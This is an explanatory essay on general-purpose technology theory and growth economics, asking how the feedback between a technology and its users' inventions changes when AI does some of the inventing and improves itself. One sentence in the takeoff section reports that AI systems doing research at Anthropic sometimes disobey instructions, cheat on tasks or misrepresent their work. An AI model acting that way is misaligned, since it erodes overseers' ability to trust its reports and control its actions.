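# General-purpose technology theory when the technology invents its own complements

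## Background: general-purpose technologies, ideas and growth

A general-purpose technology is one that many sectors use, that keeps improving, and that makes its users' own inventing more productive. Steam power, electricity and computers are the standard cases. Their large gains came late because users first had to invent things of their own. Factories, for example, got most of the benefit of electricity only after people had redesigned them around the electric motor. Artificial intelligence (AI) looks like another such technology, but it can do some of the redesigning itself, as well as some of the research that makes AI better. Growth economics provides a few ideas for assessing whether growth would then follow the old pattern or a much faster one.

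The factory case shows what this inventing involved. A steam engine drove a whole plant through shafts and belts, so owners had to put each machine where a belt could reach it, with the machines that used the most power closest to the engine. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes how manufacturers replaced this system with an electric motor on each machine between 1880 and 1930. The change saved energy, but Devine gives more weight to the increase in output per unit of capital and labour. A machine with its own motor could stand wherever it best suited the flow of work. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the installed horsepower in US manufacturing around 1900 and more than 80% by 1930, according to Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies*. Productivity in US manufacturing grew markedly faster after the First World War, which David and Wright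 (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute to a new way of running factories based on the electric dynamo.

The rearranged factory is a complement, meaning an invention, machine, skill or reorganisation that a general-purpose technology needs before it brings much benefit in a given use. A better motor in an unchanged steam-era building would have saved some fuel but done little else.

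Bresnahan and Trajtenberg give general-purpose technologies three characteristics. First, they are pervasive, because they perform a generic function that many industries need. The steam engine and the electric motor provided continuous rotary motion. Electronics provides binary logic, which came to be used even in tasks that nobody had thought of as computing, such as mixing fuel and air in a car engine. Second, they keep improving. A kilobit of computer memory cost more than four dollars in the early 1970s and less than a cent about two decades later. Third, they have innovational complementarity, meaning that improving the technology raises the return on its users' research, and users' innovations raise the return on improving the technology. Cheaper motors made it more worthwhile to redesign factories, and each redesigned factory enlarged the market for better motors. The industries that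 use the technology are called application sectors. In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, when the technology's producers and the application sectors deal at arm's length, both tend to innovate too little and too late.

### Productivity and the stock of ideas

Economists usually measure the effect of invention on an economy by total factor productivity, which is output per unit of combined capital and labour. If a factory puts its machines in a better order and produces 10% more goods with the same machines and staff, its total factor productivity rises by 10%. For a whole country, economists take the growth of output, subtract what growth in capital and labour can account for, and treat the rest as productivity growth.

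Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, does this calculation for the United States. Income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1950. More schooling accounts for roughly 0.5 percentage points of that and a larger share of people in work for 0.2, which leaves about 1.3 points for total factor productivity. Jones attributes about 0.3 of those points to a better use of talent as discrimination against women and Black Americans declined, though he treats that number as very uncertain, and the remaining point or so to new ideas.

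Ideas are central to growth because any number of people can use the same idea at once. A million workers need a million computers, but they can all use the same spreadsheet program, which has to be written only once. Paul Romer built this property into a growth model in 1990, in work that later won a Nobel Prize. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, however many people share it, and more research can make everyone richer.

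How quickly does the stock grow? Economists answer with an ideas production function, which relates the improvement in technology to the research that goes in:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · R^λ

Here A is the level of technology, R is research input (the number of researchers, to a first approximation), and dA/dt is the speed at which A rises. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, which is easier to think about:

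growth rate of A = R^λ / A^β

The exponent λ describes how the speed of progress depends on the number of people doing research at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is below 1, they make progress less than twice as fast because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances. If β is 0, they do not get harder to find. If β is 1, every doubling of technology halves the growth rate that a given number of researchers can deliver, and if β is 3, it cuts that rate to an eighth.

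Romer's model had β at 0. A constant number of researchers would then produce constant growth for ever, and doubling their number would raise the growth rate permanently. Charles Jones objected in 1995 that the American record looks nothing like this, and later data have strengthened his objection. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that US research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, or 4.3% a year, while productivity growth had stayed level or declined. Their measure of research effort is debatable, since it divides spending on research and other intellectual products by the wages of highly educated workers and leaves out research abroad. But no plausible alternative measure would show research effort staying flat, so β has to be well above 0.

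Growth can still be steady when ideas get harder to find, as long as research keeps expanding. In the fraction R^λ / A^β, the growth rate stays constant only if the top and the bottom rise at the same pace. The top rises at λ times the growth rate of research input. The bottom rises at β times the growth rate of technology. Setting the two equal gives

growth of technology = (λ/β) × growth of research input = r × growth of research input

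The ratio r = λ/β is the percentage by which technology eventually rises when cumulative research input rises by 1%, known as the returns to research. If r is 0.32 and research input grows at 4% a year, technology grows at 0.32 × 4, or about 1.3% a year. This value of r is in line with Jones's reading of the American data as roughly consistent with a β of 3 if λ is 1, which makes r about a third.

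The economy also gradually returns to this rate after a disturbance. Technological progress slows when A^β grows faster than R^λ and speeds up when A^β grows more slowly. If research input stops growing, the growth rate falls toward zero. With β at 3 and growth starting at 1.3% a year, the rate would halve in about 26 years, by which time technology would have improved by only a quarter.

This theory is called semi-endogenous growth. Growth is endogenous because it comes from research that people choose to do, but its long-run rate depends on how fast the number of researchers can grow, and ultimately on population growth, which the model takes as given. In Jones's accounting, population growth explains only about 0.3 percentage points of recent American growth. More than twice as much came from a rise in the share of people working in research, which cannot rise forever. On this view, the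 last seventy years were unusually good for growth, and growth should slow unless there is another source of research input. Jones names machines that replace people in research as one candidate.

### Steady growth and explosive growth

Clancy's *What if we could automate invention?* explains without equations why technological progress need not accelerate when people do the inventing. Suppose each step up in technology takes twice as many inventor-years as the step before, and the number of inventors doubles every century. The world then climbs one step per century indefinitely. Progress does not speed up, because reaching a higher step does not lead people to have more children. But a more advanced economy can build more machines, so if machines do the inventing, each improvement in technology raises the inputs to the next. When this feedback loop is strong enough to outweigh the growing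 difficulty of finding ideas, each doubling of technology takes less time than the one before.

If technology first doubles in 10 years and each later doubling takes 0.707 times as long as the one before (7.1 years, then 5, then 3.5), infinitely many doublings fit into 10 / (1 − 0.707), or about 34 years. The factor 0.707 is one divided by the square root of two, so this happens if the growth rate rises by about 41% each time technology doubles. The table compares this path with steady growth that also begins with a 10-year doubling.

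| Technology as a multiple of its starting level | Years needed, steady growth | Years needed, shrinking doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 17.1 |
| 8 | 30 | 22.1 |
| 16 | 40 | 25.6 |
| 32 | 50 | 28.1 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 33.1 |
| about 1 million | 200 | 34.1 |

Growth of this kind, in which the growth rate keeps rising and the equations reach infinity in finite time, is called explosive growth, or hyperbolic growth after the shape of its curve. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones) distinguishes it from growth whose rate rises without limit but stays finite at every date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives an example of theHence second case. If the level of technology, A, improves at a speed proportional to A · log A, it eventually outgrows every exponential but never becomes infinite in finite time. The ideas production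 function cannot produce this intermediate case because it uses only powers of A, so some of the talk of infinity comes from the choice of equation.

No real process doubles infinitely often. After twenty doublings on the path above, the next would have to finish in less than four days. Ord doubts that anyone who works with these models expects the curve to run all the way up. He thinks they expect some limit to take over first, as when a growing animal population runs short of food. The curve can still be useful before that point. If it fits for only five doublings and then fails completely, technology would reach 32 times its starting level after 28 years, against about 7 times under steady growth.

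### When one input cannot replace another

In both growth paths, research is a single quantity, R. But research and production actually consist of many tasks, and a machine may be superb at some and useless at others. Its effect on growth then depends on how easily one task can replace another, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, θ. θ is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%.

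Left and right shoes have an elasticity of substitution of zero. A workshop with 1,000 left shoes and 100 right shoes can sell only 100 pairs, and more left shoes would add nothing. At the other extreme, two brands of the same salt replace each other perfectly. Most inputs lie somewhere in between. When the elasticity is below 1, the scarce input limits total output. For example, if two equally important tasks have an elasticity of one half, and a machine does one of them infinitely fast while the other stays as it was, total output only doubles. With an elasticity of 1 or more, output could keep rising without limit as the first task sped up, even if the second never improved.

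Aghion and colleagues use the term "weak links" for tasks that stay slow and so limit the total, and they regard an elasticity below 1 as the natural case for research. Clancy gives the example of a laboratory where machines analyse data but only people can run experiments. Research there can progress as if machines did all of it if enough extra analysis can make up for fewer experiments; otherwise, progress depends on how fast people can run experiments.

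### Two meanings of takeoff

People who discuss AI and growth often use "takeoff" for two different events. A capability takeoff is a rapid acceleration in what AI systems can do, while an economic takeoff is a rapid acceleration in the output of the whole economy. Either could in principle happen without the other.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) take the possibility of a capability takeoff very seriously, and some of them work at the companies that might bring one about. But they accept that AI systems better than people at nearly everything might not speed up technology in general by much, because scientific experiments, regulation and setting up supply chains for specialised materials all take time. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production, to the point where machines can build more machines, would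 raise economic growth dramatically even if people still did all the research. Automating research would hasten that change but might not bring it about alone. An economy of self-copying robots would count as an economic takeoff even if their software were unremarkable, whereas a sudden jump in AI ability would not if it stayed inside a few data centres.

As of December 2026, AI systems do a large part of the research work at the companies that build them. At Anthropic, a leading AI developer, they wrote a low single-digit percentage of approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026, according to company figures that Chan and colleagues cite. The share of Anthropic's research and development work that they did on their own, with only broad human supervision, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. People still have to step in because the systems sometimes disobey instructions,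 cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they have done.

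## How a technology and its users' inventions spur each other

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg modeled innovational complementarity mathematically, first in a 1992 working paper and then in a 1995 journal article. The model has one producer of a general-purpose technology, such as a microprocessor company, and many application sectors, such as makers of computers, cars and medical scanners. Both sides do research, and each chooses how much to do based on how far the other has got.

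### What each side chooses

An application sector buys the general-purpose technology at a price w. The technology has a quality z, and the sector has a technology level T of its own. For a computer maker, w is the price of a microprocessor, z covers such things as its clock speed and number of transistors, and T is the performance of the finished computer. The sector takes w and z as given and chooses the T that makes this difference as large as possible:

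π(w, z, T) − C(T)

Here π is the sector's payoff before research costs, and C(T) is the research spending it needs to reach T. The payoff rises with z and falls with w. The sector keeps raising T until one more step would add as much to its costs as to its payoff.

Innovational complementarity is an assumption about π, namely that a step up in T is worth more when z is higher. When microprocessors improve, some design work that was too expensive to be worth doing starts to pay, so computer makers raise T. The size of their response is

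dT/dz = π_zT / (C_TT − π_TT)

The numerator is how much a better z raises the value of a further step in T. The denominator is how quickly further steps become more expensive and less valuable. Both are positive, so T rises with z. A higher z or a lower w also attracts sectors that did not find the technology worth using before. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg mention in a footnote that z might also affect the cost of users' inventing, as happens if AI does some of the inventing, but they leave this out of their model.

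The producer sells to all the application sectors. If each unit costs c to make, it chooses the z that maximises

(w − c) · X(w, z, T) − K(z)

where X is the number of units that users buy, T now stands for the technology levels of all the sectors, and K(z) is the cost of the producer's research. Users with better products of their own buy more, and Bresnahan and Trajtenberg assume that their purchases also respond more strongly to quality. A rise in any sector's T therefore gives the producer a reason to raise z. Economists call choices like these strategic complements, because more of one makes it worthwhile to do more of the other.

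### The loop in numbers

Two simple equations, which are an illustration and do not come from Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, show how far the two sides push each other:

T = 1 + a·z

z = 1 + b·T

Users raise T by a for each unit increase in z, and the producer raises z by b for each unit increase in T. Suppose a and b are both 0.5 and z starts at 1. Users choose a T of 1.5, the producer responds by raising z to 1.75, users raise T to 1.875, and the producer raises z to about 1.94. The steps keep shrinking, and both T and z settle at 2.

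Now suppose that a scientific discovery adds 1 to z before anyone has responded to it. Users raise T by 0.5, which leads the producer to add another 0.25 to z. The next round adds 0.0625, and so on. The total rise in z is

1 + 0.25 + 0.0625 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.25) = 1.33

For other values of a and b, the multiplier is 1/(1 − ab), as long as ab is below 1. T rises by a times as much, or 0.67 in the earlier example. If either side does not respond, ab is zero and the discovery adds only its original 1 to z. Even when both sides respond strongly, the loop raises technology to a higher level and then stops, so permanent growth requires a continuing supply of new discoveries.

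### Motors and machine tools

The horsepower figures Atack and Bateman compiled for US manufacturing in *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment* show how electric motors and the electricity supply grew together.

| Year | Electric motors as a share of all horsepower | Share of motor horsepower running on purchased electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 37% |
| 1909 | 25% | 36% |
| 1919 | 55% | 57% |
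| 1929 | 82% | 64% |

Energy savings cannot account for much of the benefit of electric motors. According to Devine, fuel or purchased electricity for driving machines was only about 0.5% to 3% of the cost of a factory's output. Giving each group of machines its own motor typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%, so the direct saving was less than 1% of total cost. But by 1901 many factories were reporting 20% to 30% more output from the same floor space, machines and workers. The head of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power. These reports come from enthusiastic early adopters, so the usual gain may have been smaller. Still, the gap between less than 1% and 20% is so wide that most of the benefit probably came from what users did with the motors.

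Users' inventions also helped motors to spread. Alternating-current motors were cheaper, lighter and simpler than direct-current ones, but their speed was hard to vary. This mattered less once manufacturers began to use specialised machine tools, which each ran within a narrow range of speeds. Devine could not establish whether the new motors caused this specialisation or resulted from it, a common difficulty when two developments reinforce each other. In 1904 the engineer F. B. Duncan told his colleagues that there would be no lasting progress until the motor and the tool "are designed for each other".

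Something similar happened with electricity supply. Steam turbines made electricity cheaper, but only in large power stations, so electricity companies needed many more customers. In 1905 Detroit Edison began lending motors to manufacturers and providing the engineering work for free. Manufacturers who redesigned their plants around motors then became steady buyers of its electricity.

### Why markets do too little

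Suppose a microprocessor costs $100 to make and sells for $300. A computer maker comes up with a better design and sells one more computer because of it. The $200 margin on the extra chip is part of the gain from the new design, but it goes to the chip company. The computer maker therefore does less design work than would be worthwhile for the two firms together. The chip company also does too little, because a better chip raises computer makers' profits by more than the company can collect from them. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg call this the vertical externality. An externality is an effect on other people that the person causing it neither pays for nor gets paid for.

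Changing the price does not solve the problem, because any price that rewards one side's research reduces the reward for the other's. At $100, the computer maker would receive the full reward for its designs, but the chip company would earn nothing on its chips and would have no reason to improve them. If the chip company could charge every buyer the most that buyer was willing to pay, it would collect the whole gain from better chips, but computer makers would keep nothing from better designs. Monopoly pricing is therefore not the underlying cause. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg applied this to proposals to help American chip makers with stronger patents, less foreign competition and looser antitrust rules. Such measures would give chip makers more reason to innovate, but they would also change the returns to everyone who builds things with chips.

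The horizontal externality is between users. Transistors went into hearing aids first, then radios, and later televisions and computers. When a hearing-aid maker improves its product and buys more transistors, developing better transistors becomes more profitable, which helps radio makers too. The hearing-aid maker gets nothing for helping them, so it ignores their benefit when deciding how much research to do. Each user would like the others to innovate more and to pay more of the cost of improving the shared technology.

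Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's Proposition 1 combines the two externalities. They compare the market with an imaginary planner who sells the technology at cost and counts everybody's gains. At any market price above cost, the planner achieves a higher z and a higher T in every application sector than the market does, with at least as many sectors using the technology. In the proof, users choose a lower T for any given z when they pay more than cost. The producer also chooses a lower z for any given T, because it gains less from better quality than users do in total. Each side then cuts back further in response to the other. Some sectors may stop using the technology, which shrinks the market again.

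Bresnahan and Trajtenberg assume the claim about the producer's gain. They think it more plausible than the opposite, but they accept that it could be wrong, and they could not work out when the proposition would still hold if it were. However, their comparison favors the market in one way, because their model usually has several levels at which the two sides could settle and they compare the planner's outcome with the highest.

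The two-equation illustration can show how large the loss could be. Suppose the two technologies together produce a payoff of T + z + 0.5·T·z, and research costs are T²/2 for users and z²/2 for the producer. If each side took the whole payoff into account, a and b would both be 0.5, and T and z would settle at 2. If each side instead receives only half of the joint term, 0.5·T·z, it responds half as strongly to the other's technology, so a and b are 0.25, and T and z settle at 1.33. Technology is a third lower on both sides, and the total payoff after research costs falls from 2 to 1.78.

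### Why markets are also late

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg used a version of the model in which the two sides take turns, and concluded that innovation also comes too late. The producer brings out a new generation of its technology, users develop products for it, and the producer then responds to those products. If neither side can predict what the other will do next, each plans as if the other will make no further advances. With better forecasts, each side makes larger advances, and both end up at a higher level of technology.

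Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's example was Intel's next microprocessor, the 586, which people in the industry expected in 1992 with two million transistors and at least twice the performance of the 486. Computer makers who knew this could do part of their design work in advance, although they still needed the actual chip for testing. Intel made some other computer circuits at no profit because they helped it learn what to put into future microprocessors. The equations behind this result use a shortcut, representing poor foresight by having firms give little weight to future profits.

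Sometimes the two sides do not know about each other. Bresnahan (2010), in *Generality, Recombination and Re-Use*, considers an inventor who could develop a general-purpose technology but does not know which industries would find uses for it, while those industries do not know that anyone could build it. Each side's expected profit depends on how likely it thinks the other's invention is, so if both think it very unlikely, neither invests. Even a crude first product can break this deadlock, because others can see it, try it and invent something to go with it. Bresnahan argues that this was important in the automation of office work, where inventors rarely knew enough about possible uses to plan for them from the start.

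Bresnahan and Trajtenberg state the overall result more cautiously in their published 1995 article than in the working paper. In the working paper, they wrote that "there will be" too little innovation, too late, when firms deal at arm's length, but in the article they wrote "may result in" instead.

### Large buyers and contracts

One large customer can do a lot to start the loop. In the 1950s and 1960s, the US Defense Department wanted electronic components well beyond what anyone could make. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg point out that it was willing to pay a high price and took on some of the risk by guaranteeing purchases. Cohen, Leheny and colleagues describe how it paid extra for early access to integrated circuits, which it used to make the electronics of the Minuteman II missile smaller and tougher. Chip makers used that income to improve the technology, and civilian buyers later benefited.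 In the two-equation illustration, such a customer adds to z from outside, as the scientific discovery does, and the responses of other users multiply that addition.

Robert Noyce ran the semiconductor division of Fairchild, an early chip maker. In *Integrated circuits in military equipment*, he estimated that an initial $2 million of government money had led to about $100 million of research and development, most of it paid for by companies. He also credited the military with providing a ready market for the results. The ratio of 50 to 1 probably overstates the government's influence, since companies would have done some of this research anyway.

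The buyer can also be a private company. The telephone company Bell and the computer maker IBM contributed to basic advances in microelectronics. In the nineteenth century, railways needed better steel for rails, and both railways and steamships needed metal that could contain high-pressure steam. These buyers all needed improvements badly enough to pay for them, and the improvements turned out to be useful in other industries.

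Firms could also agree on their research plans. If the producer and one application sector signed a binding contract to maximise their joint payoff, z would rise and every other sector would gain without signing, so each sector has a reason to wait for another to sign. Contracts about inventions that do not exist yet are also hard to enforce. IBM and the telephone company AT&T could once coordinate much of this work because they dominated their markets. After they lost that position, firms turned to alliances, industry consortia and standards committees, which Bresnahan and Trajtenberg expected to solve only a small part of the problem.

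### From one technology to the whole economy

This is a partial-equilibrium model, meaning it covers one group of markets and treats the rest of the economy as fixed. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg acknowledge that they infer the effects on overall growth without modelling them. They leave out wages and the supply of researchers, among other things. If better chips lead every industry to hire more engineers, engineers become more expensive and some of the extra research is no longer profitable. The loop could therefore be weaker for a whole economy than for a single industry.

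Bresnahan and Trajtenberg connect their model to growth by adding up the gains that the producer and users make as their technology improves. Part of the total exists only because both sides improved. With the joint term 0.5·T·z from the illustration, raising T from 1 to 2 adds 0.5 if z stays at 1, and raising z alone also adds 0.5. Raising both adds 1.5, which is 0.5 more than the separate gains combined. They suggested testing for this extra gain by checking whether productivity grows faster when producers and users both spend heavily on research than each side's spending would explain separately. They expected the extra gain to be large when a general-purpose technology is young and to shrink as its era ends. The working paper describes the test but does not carry it out.

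### Is the concept too loose?

Economists still disagree about whether general-purpose technologies are a distinct class. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2003), in another paper called *General Purpose Technologies*, use the concept but concede that most technologies have all three of its characteristics to some degree. The economic historian Alexander Field questioned the category by contrasting the felt-tipped pen, which has many uses but only slightly improved on earlier pens, with the cotton gin, which had one use but arguably changed a great deal. He also doubted that steam, electricity and computers have enough in common to support general lessons.

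Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, defend the concept with a stricter list of six characteristics. The technology improves together with a group of supporting technologies. It makes many further inventions possible, including some that transform the economy or society. It has no close substitutes, is used across most of the economy, and starts out crude. Felt-tipped pens don't qualify because other pens can replace them. Bekar and colleagues admit that the boundary is a matter of degree, but note that economists also distinguish monopoly from competition without being able to say exactly how many firms separate the two. This is a reasonable answer to Field's examples. Their criteria also produce a longer list of general-purpose technologies than many economists would accept, including the three-masted sailing ship.

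Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas concluded from patent records in 2004 that electricity did not fit the usual definitions of a general-purpose technology. They found that later patents citing electrical inventions came from a narrower range of fields than those citing some other kinds of invention, such as chemical ones. Bekar and colleagues reply that a patent for a radio or a computer need not cite electricity, even though neither would work without it, and that many elements of factory redesign were never patented. They are right that citations are a poor measure of this kind of dependence. But they also argue that missing evidence can only cast doubt on whether something is a general-purpose technology, never prove that it isn't, which makes the label hard to test.

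In *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb use the feedback loop between producers and users to distinguish general-purpose technologies from others. This test is closer to the model and easier to check than a list of six characteristics. They also warn against treating all such technologies alike. In a survey of nearly 87,000 US workplaces in 2000, those in big cities were more likely to have advanced internal systems, which took expertise to set up. But email and web browsing were more common in less populated areas, where cheap communication with the outside world was worth more. Someone who knew only that the internet needed complements could not have predicted this pattern.

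The evidence on growth is mixed as well. Ristuccia and Solomou (2014), in *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?*, compared manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan and found no general productivity boost from the spread of electric power. The gains differed widely between countries. Bekar and colleagues respond that a boost to the whole economy should not be part of the definition. Lasers, for example, are used everywhere from shops to hospitals, but they fitted into existing ways of working and caused no visible jump in productivity. This definition reconciles the concept with the evidence, but it also means that calling something a general-purpose technology implies nothing definite about how fast the economy will grow. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, use the concept to assess generative AI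 and still regard its future effect on productivity as uncertain.

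## What changes when the technology does its users' inventing

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model omits any effect of the technology on users' cost of inventing, because the effect "does not alter the analysis". The omission was reasonable for electric motors, since a better motor did little to help an engineer plan a factory, but AI can do some of the planning itself.

AI that does its users' inventing could change the model in three ways. It can lower users' cost of inventing, lower the cost of improving AI, and make it easier for one firm to own both the AI and the inventions that go with it.

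### Cheaper inventing for users

Suppose the user's research cost is C(T, z) instead of C(T), and a better z makes each further step in T cheaper. The user still stops where a further step in T costs as much as it earns:

π_T(w, z, T) = C_T(T, z)

The subscripts stand for rates of change, so C_T is the cost of a small further step in T. If z rises slightly, both sides of the equation change, and T has to adjust until they are equal again:

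π_zT + π_TT · dT/dz = C_Tz + C_TT · dT/dz

Solving for the user's response gives

dT/dz = (π_zT − C_Tz) / (C_TT − π_TT)

The only new term is C_Tz, the effect of a better z on the cost of a further step. It is negative, so subtracting it makes the numerator larger, and the denominator is still positive. Users therefore still invent more when the technology improves, as Bresnahan and Trajtenberg said. But the response is now stronger, which affects how far the loop between users and producers can go.

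Users would respond to better AI even if π_zT were zero. Better AI does not make an existing drug work better, but a drug company will look for more new drugs if AI makes them cheaper to find. In some industries, this kind of use could make users more responsive to improvements in AI while giving developers less reason to make them. A factory with electric motors kept buying electricity for as long as it ran, whereas a drug company needs AI to find a drug but not to make each pill.

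Bresnahan treats an invention that lowers the cost of a later one as equivalent to an invention that makes the later one more valuable. The two are equivalent for society as a whole, but not for an inventor who keeps only part of the value. Suppose a new product would be worth $100, its inventor would keep 40% of that, and the research would cost $50. If the product's value rises by $20, the inventor keeps $48, which still doesn't cover the research. If the research cost falls by $20 instead, to $30, the inventor keeps $40 and makes a $10 profit.

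AI could therefore offset some of the underinvestment in Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, unless developers charge so much that they take most of what users save on research. But those savings are another benefit of better AI, and developers will take them into account only as far as they can charge for them, so developers' own research could fall even further short of what would be best for everyone.

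### How much a stronger response matters

In the two-equation illustration, T and z both settled at 2 when users' response, a, and the producer's response, b, were each 0.5. That value of a came from a research cost of T²/2. If AI cuts this cost by 0.3·T·z, a rises to 0.8. The table shows what happens if b rises by the same amount, for example because users buy more AI for their research.

| a and b | Level at which T and z settle | Total rise in z after a discovery that adds 1 |
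|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 2.8 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 10.3 |
| 1 | no finite level | no limit |

Raising the value from 0.8 to 0.95 strengthens each response by less than a fifth but quadruples the final level. In this range, small measurement errors make forecasts unreliable. If the true value were 0.95 and an economist measured it as 0.91, the predicted level would be 11 instead of 20.

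When a and b are 1, every round of responses adds the same amount, so T and z never settle. When they are above 1, each round adds more than the one before. If a and b stayed the same and every round took equally long, growth would be only exponential. It would be explosive if the rounds also became shorter, as they might if AI sped up product development.

These numbers are illustrative, not estimates. The equations are also linear, so users respond as strongly to the hundredth improvement as to the first. With diminishing returns, the response weakens as the technology advances. Suppose each side's level is instead twice the square root of the other's. At a level of 1, the responses are as strong as in the last row of the table, but they weaken as T and z rise, and T and z both settle at 4. In the formula for dT/dz, the response weakens if C_TT grows with T, that is, if the cost of further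 steps rises ever more steeply.

### AI that improves AI

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg also left out what they called learning by inventing, in which inventing one part of a general-purpose technology lowers the cost of inventing the next. AI could strengthen this effect by doing part of the research on its own successors. In the illustration, the producer's equation becomes

z = 1 + b·T + s·z

where s is how much further the producer raises z, for each unit of z, because AI has made its research cheaper. The next table keeps b at 0.5 and compares this change with cheaper inventing for users.

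| Change | a | s | z settles at | T settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| AI lowers users' cost of inventing | 0.8 | 0 | 2.5 | 3 |
| AI lowers the cost of improving AI | 0.5 | 0.25 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.25 | 4.3 | 4.4 |

The two changes add 0.5 and 1 to z separately, but 2.3 together. There is no finite level once s + a·b reaches 1, which happens at s = 0.75 if a and b are both 0.5.

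An s of 1 would be enough for AI to keep improving even if it had no users. This departs from the older theory, in which the producer of a general-purpose technology needs its users' inventions to make further improvement worthwhile. The rest of the economy would still need those inventions to benefit from AI, so AI's capabilities could take off well before the economy does. Whether s is close to 1 depends on how quickly AI research gets harder and on the chips and other inputs it needs.

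### Methods of inventing

The idea of a technology that helps people invent is much older than modern AI. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg quote the economist Zvi Griliches, who in 1957 called hybrid corn "the invention of a method of inventing". Hybrid corn was a method breeders could reuse to develop better corn for each new locality. Baily and colleagues trace the phrase back further, to the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead in 1925.

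Iain Cockburn, Rebecca Henderson and Scott Stern asked in the late 2010s whether machine learning was an invention of this kind. As Baily and colleagues recount, the three pointed out that much research is a search through many candidates, each of which takes a lot of work to examine. Better predictions about which candidates will succeed reduce the work needed for such research in many fields at once.

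Baily and colleagues compare three kinds of technology. Light bulbs made work safer and easier, but once every workplace had them, they stopped adding to productivity growth. The electric dynamo kept improving and led to a long series of inventions, each with a temporary effect on growth, so the dynamo's total effect lasted longer. The microscope made research itself more efficient. Baily and colleagues argue that generative AI resembles both the dynamo and the microscope.

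They also write that inventions like the microscope produce "a sustained increase in productivity growth". This is doubtful if ideas get harder to find. Suppose a new method doubles the productivity of research once and then stops improving. With λ at 1 and β at 3, as in Jones's reading of the American data, growth would jump and then gradually return to its old rate, leaving technology about 26% higher than it would otherwise have been. In the long run, the microscope would then raise the level of technology but not its growth rate, like the light bulb. The method has to keep improving to have a lasting effect on growth, so it matters that AI also resembles the dynamo.

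Baily and colleagues' evidence that AI helps with research is suggestive but indirect. Anthropic matched conversations with its AI model Claude to work tasks, and Baily and colleagues estimated from the results that scientists accounted for 6.4% of use, about seven times their share of US employment. But the matching relied on what people asked about, not their jobs, so a student with a physics question could count as a physicist. Tasks directly part of scientific discovery made up only 0.9% of use.

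They also found that in 2023 about 60 listed companies a quarter began to mention AI in connection with research on their earnings calls. US patents related to AI rose by about half from 2018 and stayed at that level, but patents for research on AI don't show that AI was helping people do research. Early drafts cited a study in which AI greatly sped up the discovery of new materials, but the author's institution and other researchers have since questioned whether the study was genuine.

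None of this measures how much more people discovered with AI's help, and it describes much weaker systems than those of 2026. AI now does so much of Anthropic's research that there is little doubt it can be a method of inventing, at least in AI research.

### Growth by combining ideas

One way to think about how AI could help people find new ideas starts with a theory the economist Martin Weitzman proposed in 1998. In his theory, new ideas come from combining old ones, much as plant breeders cross varieties. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) repeats his example of Thomas Edison, who got the idea for an electric lighting network by combining his light bulb with the existing gas distribution system.

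Ten ideas can form 45 pairs, 100 can form 4,950, and 1,000 can form 499,500. The number of possible inventions can therefore grow faster than exponentially. But someone has to work out which combinations are any good, and Bresnahan explains that in Weitzman's theory the growing cost of doing this eventually limits growth.

To see how much this limit can matter, suppose there are 100 ideas and one pair in 100 produces a useful new idea. If researchers can check 1,000 pairs a year, they find ten new ideas a year and have 150 ideas after five years. If they could check every new pair as it arose, they would have about 2,000 by then, but they would have to check about 142,000 pairs in the fifth year alone.

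AI can lower this cost, for example by ranking possible drugs or materials so that researchers test only the most promising. If the tests themselves stay slow and expensive, the gain will be much smaller than in this example. The share of useful pairs might also fall as researchers use up the obvious combinations.

### Why more AI could make research less ambitious

Bazzichi and colleagues study which ideas firms choose to combine when AI does more of the research. In their model, combinations of distant ideas succeed less often than combinations of similar ones, but they add more to knowledge and earn more when they succeed. A successful firm has a monopoly until the next innovator displaces it. AI makes all combinations easier, especially distant ones, so one might expect firms to try more distant combinations.

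However, a distant combination also creates more opportunities for rivals to build on. More of them start doing research, and they displace the firm sooner. The value of its monopoly is

yearly profit / (discount rate + yearly rate of displacement)

Bazzichi and colleagues' simulations use a 5% discount rate. If a more ambitious invention raises the rate of displacement by a tenth, the monopoly loses less than 2% of its value when that rate starts at 1% a year, but about 8% when AI has already pushed it up to 50% a year. The loss from creating opportunities for others therefore grows as innovation speeds up, and it can eventually outweigh the help AI gives with distant combinations.

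In the main simulation, firms combine increasingly distant ideas until AI does about 80% of research tasks, and then start choosing closer ones. Knowledge still grows faster and faster, because smaller advances arrive more often. In another simulation, distant inventions are more valuable and create more opportunities for others, and research firms interfere with each other less. Firms then turn to closer combinations once AI does about 25% of the tasks, and knowledge growth peaks when AI does about 70%, then slows.

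This result depends on the assumption that distant inventions create more opportunities for rivals than other inventions do. If they didn't, further automation would never make firms less ambitious. Bazzichi and colleagues also assume an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 between research tasks, so weak links don't cause the slowdown in their model, though they could slow research further.

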